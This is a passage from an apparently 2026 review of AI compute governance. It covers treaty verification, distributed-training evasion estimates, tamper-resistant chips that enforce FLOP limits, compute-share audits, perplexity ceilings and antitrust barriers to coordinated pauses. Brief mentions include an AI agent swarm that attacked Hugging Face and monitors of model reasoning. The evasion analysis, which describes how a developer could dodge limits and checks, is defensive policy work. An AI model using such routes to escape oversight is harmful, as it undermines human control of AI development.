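| Re-running declared work | Yes | – | – | – |
| Limits on links between chips | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
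| Tracking chip production | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Register of chip locations | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite images | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Monitoring electricity use | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | – | – | – |

Neither Al Ramiah and colleagues nor Aguirre includes a method for finding hidden chips. Aguirre relies more on licences and on chips that can be switched off remotely, which doesn't address older chips without such a switch. The MIRI draft uses every method in the table, and it needs them most because it has the lowest ceiling.

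Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the ceiling falls, verification first fails at finding hidden chips. Inspectors can watch declared chips one by one however low the ceiling is, but a smaller hidden cluster is enough to exceed a lower ceiling, and smaller clusters are harder to find. A treaty that lowers its ceiling every year to keep up with better algorithms therefore becomes steadily harder to verify. Baker and colleagues doubt that any treaty could prevent a given level of capability indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

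### Training spread over many small sites

MIRI's draft allows a site to have up to 16 H100s without registering. That many chips would need years to reach the ceiling, but a developer might connect several such sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI study, Rahman (2026) asks whether a well-funded developer could train a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B this way, using only ordinary internet connections while the authorities actively searched for the sites.

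Rahman built a simulator that estimates how much of the computation would be wasted:

effective compute = operations performed × η × χ.

The factor η is the share of the work that remains useful when distant sites can exchange only a little information. The factor χ covers a further loss, which arises because small sites can only hold a fairly small model that the developer has to train for longer than is efficient. Rahman took the values from published experiments and extended them to larger runs.

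The simulator suggests that spreading training across sites is possible but wasteful. After allowing for η, hardware for the equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in one data centre would cost less than $2 million. The cost rises to about $31 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, $440 million for a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶ FLOP. Over the same range, the number of sites rises from a handful to several thousand. At 10²⁶ FLOP, χ is so low that the model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

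Rahman allows two years for a run. The limit comes from a model in which waiting is sometimes better than starting, because a later run can use better chips, better algorithms and more money. The longest worthwhile run is one divided by the sum of their yearly growth rates. At current rates this is about four and a half months. Under the treaty, Rahman assumes much slower growth, which gives

1 / (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03) ≈ 2 years.

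A treaty that slows progress gives a cheat more time, because the secret model takes longer to become outdated. But a longer operation is easier to discover. Rahman finds that even six months would be enough to exceed the legal thresholds by a wide margin.

These estimates are least certain for the largest runs. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and many of the efficiency figures come from much smaller experiments. At MIRI's ceiling, however, the simulator extrapolates only a factor of two beyond the largest published run. The study weakens the case for a low ceiling, even though it comes from MIRI, which proposed one.

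Rahman also rates possible countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Private developers would struggle to buy hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars without anyone noticing, and each additional site means more people who might talk. Rahman suggests rewarding those who do, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill that would do the same for chip smuggling. Such rewards would not help much against a foreign government that controls its own staff, so Rahman combines them with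 inspections and intelligence work.

### MIRI's revised definition of a cluster

The original draft measured a cluster only by its computing power. In April 2026 MIRI announced in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, would also have to register. Sixteen H100s have exactly that much. The draft had always forbidden secret training across several sites, but a developer caught with one small site could deny that the site was part of a larger network.

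The memory limit restricts how large a model each unregistered site can hold. According to MIRI, this would force a cheater to use five times as many sites and pay nearly twice as much. Rahman's study, published a month later, also finds that a cheater would need five times as many sites, but estimates that a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost only about 50% more. In both estimates, the main benefit is that the additional sites give inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to discover the network. Ordinary research workstations and most single servers stay below the limit, so it places little burden on honest users.

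The new rule helps least with runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's treaty most needs it. The cheapest arrangement in Rahman's study for a run of that size already stays within the memory limit, so the rule doesn't make it more expensive. MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and that someone would be bound to report it. Rahman estimates far fewer sites, and a run just above the ceiling would need only a few, with a small staff.

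Lowering the registration limit below 16 H100s would force a cheater to use more sites, but it would also bring more universities and small companies under inspection. Tracking individual chips would be more effective, because even a small hidden site has to get its chips from somewhere. Rahman rates a register highest when chips can also confirm their own location, but existing chips can't do this, and most can't be upgraded to do it.

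## Chips that refuse to exceed a limit

A chip that stops working at the limit would prevent a breach, whereas inspectors mostly find out about one after it has begun. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes the most detailed design of this kind, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

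Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a much smaller chip called a guarantee processor. This processor would monitor the data going in and out, keep records and sign statements about them with a secret key. It could also block the AI chip. If sensors detected that someone had opened the enclosure, the device would delete the key and, in a stricter version, destroy the AI chip. The designers would publish the plans so that rival states could look for hidden flaws.

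### Keeping a running count

A single chip can't tell how large a training run is, because thousands of chips share the work and each one performs only ordinary arithmetic. In the scheme proposed by Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the count therefore travels with the data:

1. The owner switches the chip off and on again, which clears its memory. The guarantee processor gives the new session an identification number and sets its count to zero.
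2. While the chip works, the guarantee processor adds up its FLOP, for example from the chip's built-in counters.
3. When the chip sends results to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log of every session that contributed to them and how many FLOP each performed.
4. The receiving processor merges this log with its own. If a session appears in both, it keeps the higher figure.

The log lists each session separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and two groups of chips have used 6 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³, where both figures include the same 2 × 10²³ of earlier work. The true total is 9 × 10²³, so the groups may combine their results. Adding the two figures would give 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. Even for a million chips, the log takes up only about 30 megabytes.

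The count includes everything that influenced the final model, such as a teacher model's output, but can miss failed attempts that the developer threw away. A developer could also try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors check samples of incoming data, or that the processor delay large amounts of unexplained data. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, they calculate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months. A patient developer could still exceed the limit tenfold, so the delay can't replace the audit.

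### Proving the total without revealing the model

The guarantee processors can turn the detailed log into a short receipt. One receipt might record how much each of three devices contributed to a model, a second might give only the sum, and a third might show only that the sum was below 10²⁴ FLOP. A processor signs the final receipt with its secret key, and an outsider checks the signature with a matching public key. The outsider learns that the model was trained within the limit, but sees none of its parameters, data or code.

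A receipt for one model doesn't prove that the developer has no larger one, so inspectors would still have to account for the full capacity of the developer's chips. Signed receipts for all the work and idle time are much harder to fake than the owner's logs.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the processor that produced it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that outsiders scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the published design. Each device could also contain processors from three manufacturers and act only when two agree, so that one compromised supplier can't falsify the result.

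### Stopping at the limit

A processor that can prove how much compute a training run has used can also enforce a limit, by blocking any operation that would take the run over it. In the example with two groups of chips, the processor would not combine their results if they had no earlier work in common.

A compute limit is among the easier rules for a chip to enforce, because it depends on something the processor can measure. A ban on harmful hacking would be much harder to enforce because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, a chip performs the same computation to find a software flaw whether the user wants to repair or exploit it.

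The limit would achieve little if the owner could copy an almost finished model to ordinary chips and continue training there. The rule can prevent this by keeping the model encrypted outside the enclosure, so that only other guarded chips can read it.

### Who can change the rule?

In the simplest arrangement, a chip owner accepts a limit for a fixed period, cannot remove it early, and can prove to others that the limit is binding. This is precommitment in Strotz's sense, and because the owner can prove it, it can also influence rivals, as Schelling described. If Anthropic had put a three-year compute limit on its chips in September 2023, its board couldn't have lifted the limit in February 2026. But the company could still have bought or rented chips without the limit.

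*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that, under a treaty, a few major states or blocs each hold a signing key. The chips accept a new rule only if every key holder has signed it. Each rule expires, for example after three months, and a chip locks if its owner hasn't installed a valid replacement by then. Expiry is necessary because the owner controls what information reaches the chip, and so could block an order to stop, although it can't forge a new permission.

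| Arrangement | Who can loosen the limit | What happens without a new agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's commitment for a fixed period | Nobody until the period ends | The limit lapses |
| Licence from one government | That government | Chips stop when the licence expires |
| Unanimous approval by several states | All of them together | Chips stop, unless enough states extend the old rule |
| Majority vote among many states | The required majority | Chips stop, unless enough states extend the old rule |

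Extensions prevent a failed negotiation from shutting down every guarded chip, but states could abuse them. If one state's signature is enough, a government could publicly approve a stricter rule while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. If extensions need signatures from two of three states, any two can threaten to let all the chips lock unless the third gives in. The designers suggest using signing devices that can't approve two conflicting rules, but the details still need research.

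Guarantee processors keep time, so the states could also write yearly reductions of the ceiling into the original rule. Extending that rule during a dispute would then continue the reductions.

No arrangement in the table stops the key-holders from loosening the limit together. The original idea for flexHEGs included permanent restrictions on future rules, but Petrie and colleagues think early versions probably can't include them. They also doubt that whoever sets the rules would agree to such restrictions.

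### Could a government compel an override?

Whether a chip's limit can bind a developer depends mainly on who holds the keys needed to change it. A government that holds the only key can lift the limit whenever it likes, and it may be able to force a company in its territory to use a key on its behalf. If a change needs both American and Chinese signatures, neither government can get the other country's signature by giving orders at home.

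A government could still build new chips without the guarantee processor. This would take time, and no country currently makes the most advanced chips on its own, so others would have a chance to react. Secretly breaking the protection on existing chips would be more dangerous. The government could then refuse to sign any change to the rules and leave its rivals bound by a limit it no longer obeyed.

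For this reason, the designers think an agreement that uses the chips only to verify compliance may be more stable than one that also enforces the limit. In their simple model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two states, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If an open race has a probability d of catastrophe, and the first state to break the agreement has a probability p of winning if there is none, breaking it pays only if

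W × (1 − d) × p > 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, a state gains from breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning, p, is above 74%. If W is 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Under an agreement that only verifies compliance, the other state can start racing as soon as it detects the breach, which keeps p close to 50%. If the other state's own chips enforce the limit, it has to find a way to unlock them before it can race.

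This is a good argument against requiring unanimity, but a weaker one against enforcement. The states could agree in advance that a proven violator loses its veto, so that the others could release their own chips. They would have to agree on what counts as proof, and detection would still need to be fast. Verification alone also does nothing to stop a developer or a new government that has changed its mind.

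### How close the hardware is

Much of this is still at the design stage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a pause button, describes flexHEGs as "conceptual". Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measures a chip's power draw in fine detail. That could help with counting, but it is far from a sealed system that can stop a large training run.

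The enclosure is hard to engineer because a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat and large clusters break down often. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians need to reach faulty parts, but every opening in the enclosure also gives someone a chance to tamper with it.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the system into all leading chip designs. The new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones from the most advanced AI work. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, that would happen some time between 2030 and 2034. Replacing the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster could be faster, because many of these cards already contain a processor and all traffic between servers passes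 through them. If this proved straightforward, deployment might take two to four years.

A quicker but weaker option is to change the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, so that the chip needs a new licence from time to time. This requires the manufacturer's help, and an attacker with physical access may be able to defeat it. On some chips, a well-timed change in voltage makes the security check accept unauthorised firmware.

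### What American law may require

The US Congress is considering a much more modest requirement in the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that aims to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The March 2026 text, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department one year after passage to require a security mechanism on exported chips that can show whether someone has diverted them.

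This mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip, since periodic inspections would also count. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill doesn't require companies to include location tracking or remote shutdown. The Commerce Department could also waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

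The strictest option in the bill would have chips send signals that reveal their approximate location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could implement them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

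Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders cleared the bill in early December 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has done so every year for half a century. Even if the bill becomes law, it won't require chips to count FLOP, and it won't cover chips that American developers use in the US. But it could help a future cap, because chips that prove their location need a secure identity, and so does a guarantee processor.

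### Chips already sold

A rule that applies only to new chips does not constrain old ones. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows 2.3-fold a year. If every new chip had a guarantee processor from a certain date and all the old chips kept working, the old chips would provide 43% of computing power after one year and 8% after three.

Even a small remainder of chips matters if the ceiling is low. One per cent of the leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted is about 200,000 chips. If each performed like an H100, a training run on them could exceed even a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP within months.

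*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a census of existing chips, followed by a recall to add guarantee processors to some of them. A few large companies own most of these chips, so a census could cover the great majority, but inspectors would still have to search for hidden ones. The designers would probably exempt gaming chips, because recalling them all would be impractical.

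They argue that these gaps are tolerable because controls need to cover only the most advanced AI. Better algorithms help everyone, so developers with the most computing power should stay ahead and can use their stronger models for defence. This argument works for rules on how leading developers behave, but not for a cap meant to hold everyone below a certain level. Developers who obey such a cap stop advancing, and someone with enough old chips could overtake them.

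### Tampering, surveillance and power

Petrie and Aarne accept that a state could probably break into the best secure enclosures available today. But they argue that it would have to break into many of them, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, and that inspectors would check random samples for damage. This protects a high limit better than a low one like MIRI's, which about 1,000 unlocked H100s could exceed.

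A software flaw could be worse, because an attacker might use it to unlock every chip at once. Stolen signing keys could have a similar effect if the thief had enough of them. Public designs, rewards for finding flaws and regular updates reduce this danger. But the update system is also a target, and a faulty update could lock chips that many companies rely on. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would therefore still need to detect violations that the chips fail to prevent.

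The designers respond to concerns about surveillance by saying that owners can see what they are proving and can refuse to prove it. That is reassuring if the chips only verify, but much less so if an owner who refuses loses the licence to use them. The original design was meant to work without any authority knowing who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions will need physical inspections, and therefore a register of owners and locations.

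Whoever sets the rules could also use them to control who may compute. A government that held the only key could shut down a critic's data centre, and a group of states could write rules that slow the chips a rival mainly uses. The designers would therefore require several major states to approve each rule and would keep enforcement off personal devices. They also suggest permanently exempting some computation, such as small clusters and approved models. But states couldn't reliably correct a mistake in that exemption later, so an overly generous one would become a lasting loophole.

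The designers add that if governments come to see AI as being as dangerous as nuclear weapons, they will try to control computing anyway, and that flexHEGs would let them do so with more privacy and shared control. That is plausible, but unlike inspectors, whom a government can send home when an agreement ends, locks built into the world's AI chips would remain, and so would the temptation to use them for other purposes.

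## Limits agreed among American companies

Chips with built-in limits are unlikely to do most of the leading companies' computing before 2030. During 2026, employees and executives of those companies, along with outside researchers, proposed joint limits that could start sooner because they rely on records, auditors and shared measurements. The proposals differ in what they would limit, and American competition law may forbid the most binding versions.

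### From an employees' letter to Amodei's essay

A public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, signed by 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wrote that competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, the use of AI to build better AI. They wanted to prepare for a slowdown and were not yet asking for one, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

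The US government could already restrict individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. But these measures only restricted access to finished models, and the companies could still train new ones.

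A week after the letter, Lifland and colleagues listed four options for an American law. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

Under the second option, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves at most 5% for building stronger models. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results produced with the 25%, so a company that used it to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to judge whether a project counts as safety research. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026, so the 70% minimum would require it to more than double that share.

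The third option limits which models a company may use for its own AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A model completed in January could not help build its successors until October, which would slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. Auditors would have to be able to tell whether staff are using a newer model for research or for something else. Lifland and colleagues recommend either this lag or the minimum shares, but consider a ceiling on monthly risk the best rule if the government can prepare for it properly.

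Other researchers also prefer limits on research to limits on single training runs. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose defining when automated research becomes dangerous and then encouraging companies to move resources to safer work, though they are unsure whether pacing does more good than harm. The forum post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total computing power a company uses for internal research, as less harmful than a ban on new data centres or a six-month pause in training.

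In September, Amodei, the head of a leading company, joined the call for limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but he now thought that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

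Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

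Evaluators can check whether a company keeps to a limit, but having evaluators doesn't impose one. Their access also seems narrower than promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wrote in December that the companies were not letting evaluators see everything an employee could, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The executives who endorsed Amodei's essay didn't all mean the same thing by pacing. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would cap deployment, but companies could still use their strongest models to build stronger ones. Amodei wanted capabilities themselves to improve more slowly.

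In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The objection has some force even if Amodei is sincere, because a joint slowdown tends to preserve the companies' current ranking. Amodei himself presents it as a benefit that companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

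In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wants it to set speed limits that prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and to pace the frontier as a whole. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic was more guarded in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where investors can sue over misleading statements. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company wrote that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors and rivals therefore had no reason to expect Anthropic to slow down by itself.

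### Auditing how companies use their computing power

A rule about shares of computing power needs reliable figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November by two members of the group behind the August options, proposes a way to produce them. Each company would log all its computing, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them.

The log records how many GPU-hours each job used, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. It also records the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The remaining details depend on the kind of work:

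- For research and development, the log identifies the code and datasets, along with any further jobs or AI agents that the job started.
- For work that serves customers, it shows which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the results later fed into training. It includes transcripts unless the customer's data may not be stored.
- For internal use of a model, it also points to any AI research jobs that the model launched.
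- For monitoring, it shows which other jobs the monitor was watching.

In one of Dean and Larsen's example entries, a researcher uses 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to run a training script on a named dataset. An auditor who doubts the label "research" or "monitoring" can look up the code and follow the links from an AI agent to the experiments it started.

The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Human reviewers and AI systems sort the work into capability research and everything else. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. The company also estimates how much of its hardware was idle, because a developer could otherwise hide research in time it reported as idle.

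They suggest that companies publish the result every two weeks, together with the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, drawn at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used. Readers could then judge whether the company had labelled its largest projects honestly.

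The following table compares Dean and Larsen's two example reports. The last row is what remains after the other two.

| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards, other research and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

The 66% includes 2% for customer use that feeds into training. The figures illustrate the method and don't describe any particular company.

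Because the log covers all of a company's computing, this approach avoids disputes over what counts towards a single training run. The company can also keep using its chips to serve paying customers, so the limit costs it less than a pause would. However, it can spend that revenue on more chips, which increases the amount of computing a fixed share allows.

That growth matters a great deal. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a cut from 66% to 20% takes capability research back to the amount it had 10 months earlier:

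log₂(66 / 20) × 6 months ≈ 10 months.

From then on, research would continue to grow as fast as before, but 10 months behind. Cutting the share to the 5% that the August proposal allows would put it about 22 months behind. Better algorithms would shorten both delays. To slow the growth itself, the permitted share would have to keep falling, or the limit would have to apply to the total amount of research computing, as the forum post suggests.

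Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. A company might do research on computers outside the log, or label capability research as something else. Executives could lie to the auditor, or staff could deceive the executives. Dean and Larsen also worry about honest errors, since a team whose project is hard to classify will be inclined to choose the label that leaves it more computing power.

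With additional checks, they argue, an auditor could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to mislead it. If this means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reports using 20% for capability research could really be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reports. That would be accurate enough to confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but not to settle a dispute about whether a company had used 20% or 24%. The 6% is also an estimate that only audits of real companies could confirm.

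Under the broad definition of capability research, safety research that also makes models more capable would count against the same 20% as an attempt to build a stronger model. A narrower definition would protect such safety research but make it easier for companies to mislabel capability research. The August proposal avoids this choice through publication, but this would reveal safety research that could also help rivals or attackers.

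The audit only measures what a company does, so a law or an agreement would still have to set the limit and punish a breach. Dean and Larsen would start by having companies include the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, although that law's penalties are small for these companies. As soon as possible, they would like to move the figures into financial reports, where a false statement carries real liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would then investigate their own companies more thoroughly, to be sure they weren't signing something untrue.

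The two-week interval is much shorter than the delays of many months that matter in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Even if an audit took several weeks after each report, rivals would learn of an openly reported increase in time to respond, but a successful deception could last much longer.

### Perplexity as a ceiling

A company could obey a limit on research computing and still advance quickly if it found much better algorithms. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 22 November essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes common limits on a property of the model itself. In an earlier essay, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

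Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 at one position and 1/8 at the next. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 0.69 and 2.08, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to this average, which is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 at both positions has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

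Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The scores measure the models after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The perplexities in the second column are correct only if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
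| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, which could reason productively in steps |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further major capabilities, which nobody can yet name |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit and not cross it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on the next limit. He expects that AI could bring a sudden series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

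According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or when it might take effect. A milestone such as "a successor" to today's monitors also needs a test that a developer can fail. Otherwise each company could declare its own new monitor good enough, just as OpenAI judged for itself in August whether it had met the conditions for restarting its large training run.

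A cap based on perplexity has two advantages over one based on a count of FLOP. Better pretraining algorithms lower a model's perplexity, so they bring a developer closer to the limit instead of loosening it. A developer can also measure perplexity repeatedly during training and stop before crossing the limit, whereas most capability tests come too late for that.

But perplexity doesn't measure the capabilities a model gains after pretraining. As thezvi notes, OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable through reasoning and other post-training. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, the limit would have allowed most of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this gap, so he wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. A separate limit on post-training compute,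 like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would be an obvious addition.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. For example, one model might divide a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. Another might divide it into 200 tokens with a log-perplexity of 1.00 per token, for the same total. Both models predict the passage equally well, but a rule against scores below 0.90 would allow only the second. Dividing the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens would solve this.

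With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This direct comparison was possible because Microsoft had access to the data and happened to use the same tokens as OpenAI. Other companies would need a common test first. Thezvi called on Anthropic to publish its scores too, but suspected that securities law made this risky until the restrictions after its listing ended on 14 December.

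The choice of test text would matter even more under a binding limit. Companies normally want low perplexity, but a company near a cap would want its model to appear less capable than it is. It could, for example, train on less text of the kind used in the test. Outside evaluators would therefore have to choose the text and keep it secret from the developer, so they could not use one company's internal code.

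The right number is also uncertain. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He also warns that some unpredictability in text can't be removed, so scores will fall more slowly as they approach an unknown minimum, and each small improvement will bring a larger gain in ability. Close to that minimum, a measurement error of 0.01 might make a dangerous model look acceptable.

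### When rivals may lawfully agree to stop

Under Pachocki's common limits, competitors would promise each other not to build better products, and American law generally restricts such promises. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements are illegal "per se", which means the court doesn't consider the reasons for them. Agreements among competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks like an agreement of this kind.

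Safety might not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it contradicted the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mainly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers can't rely on that. If they wrongly advise that an agreement is legal, the company faces years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

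The risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities and stops work on any model that fails. Other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models. All of them hold back deployment and related publications, and restrict access to similar models already in use. Work resumes once the developers have studied the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

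Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The table combines them with Felstead's view of the legal risk.

| Version | What holds a developer to the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree to pause together | Their promises to one another | High, and possibly illegal per se |
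| Each developer has a contract with the same auditor | The contract with the auditor | Lower, but one firm's failed test still stops its rivals |
| A law requires tests and pauses | The state | Low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but also help to prove that competitors made an illegal agreement. A court would probably refuse to enforce a contract that violated the Sherman Act. A developer that wanted to resume training could then use competition law to get out of the agreement, and the terms meant to bind the developer may help its case.

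By this reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI can each invite evaluators with little legal risk, and each can decide for itself to publish its compute shares. A promise to stay above a common perplexity limit is much riskier. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal competition law, have opened a public inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Guidance that placed safety pauses under the rule of reason would help, but state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires pauses. He doesn't want AI companies to have a general exemption from competition law, because they could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

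Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a test result must be to trigger a pause and how similar another model must be for the pause to cover it. A law or contract would have to settle both. If it defined "similar" too broadly, a developer that had fallen behind could gain from failing a test, because the leaders would have to pause too.

### The White House accord and the new Congress

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days, insisting that the United States had to stay ahead of China (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The Chinese government was also hostile. However, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the United States could restrict its own companies' computing power and probably keep part of its lead.

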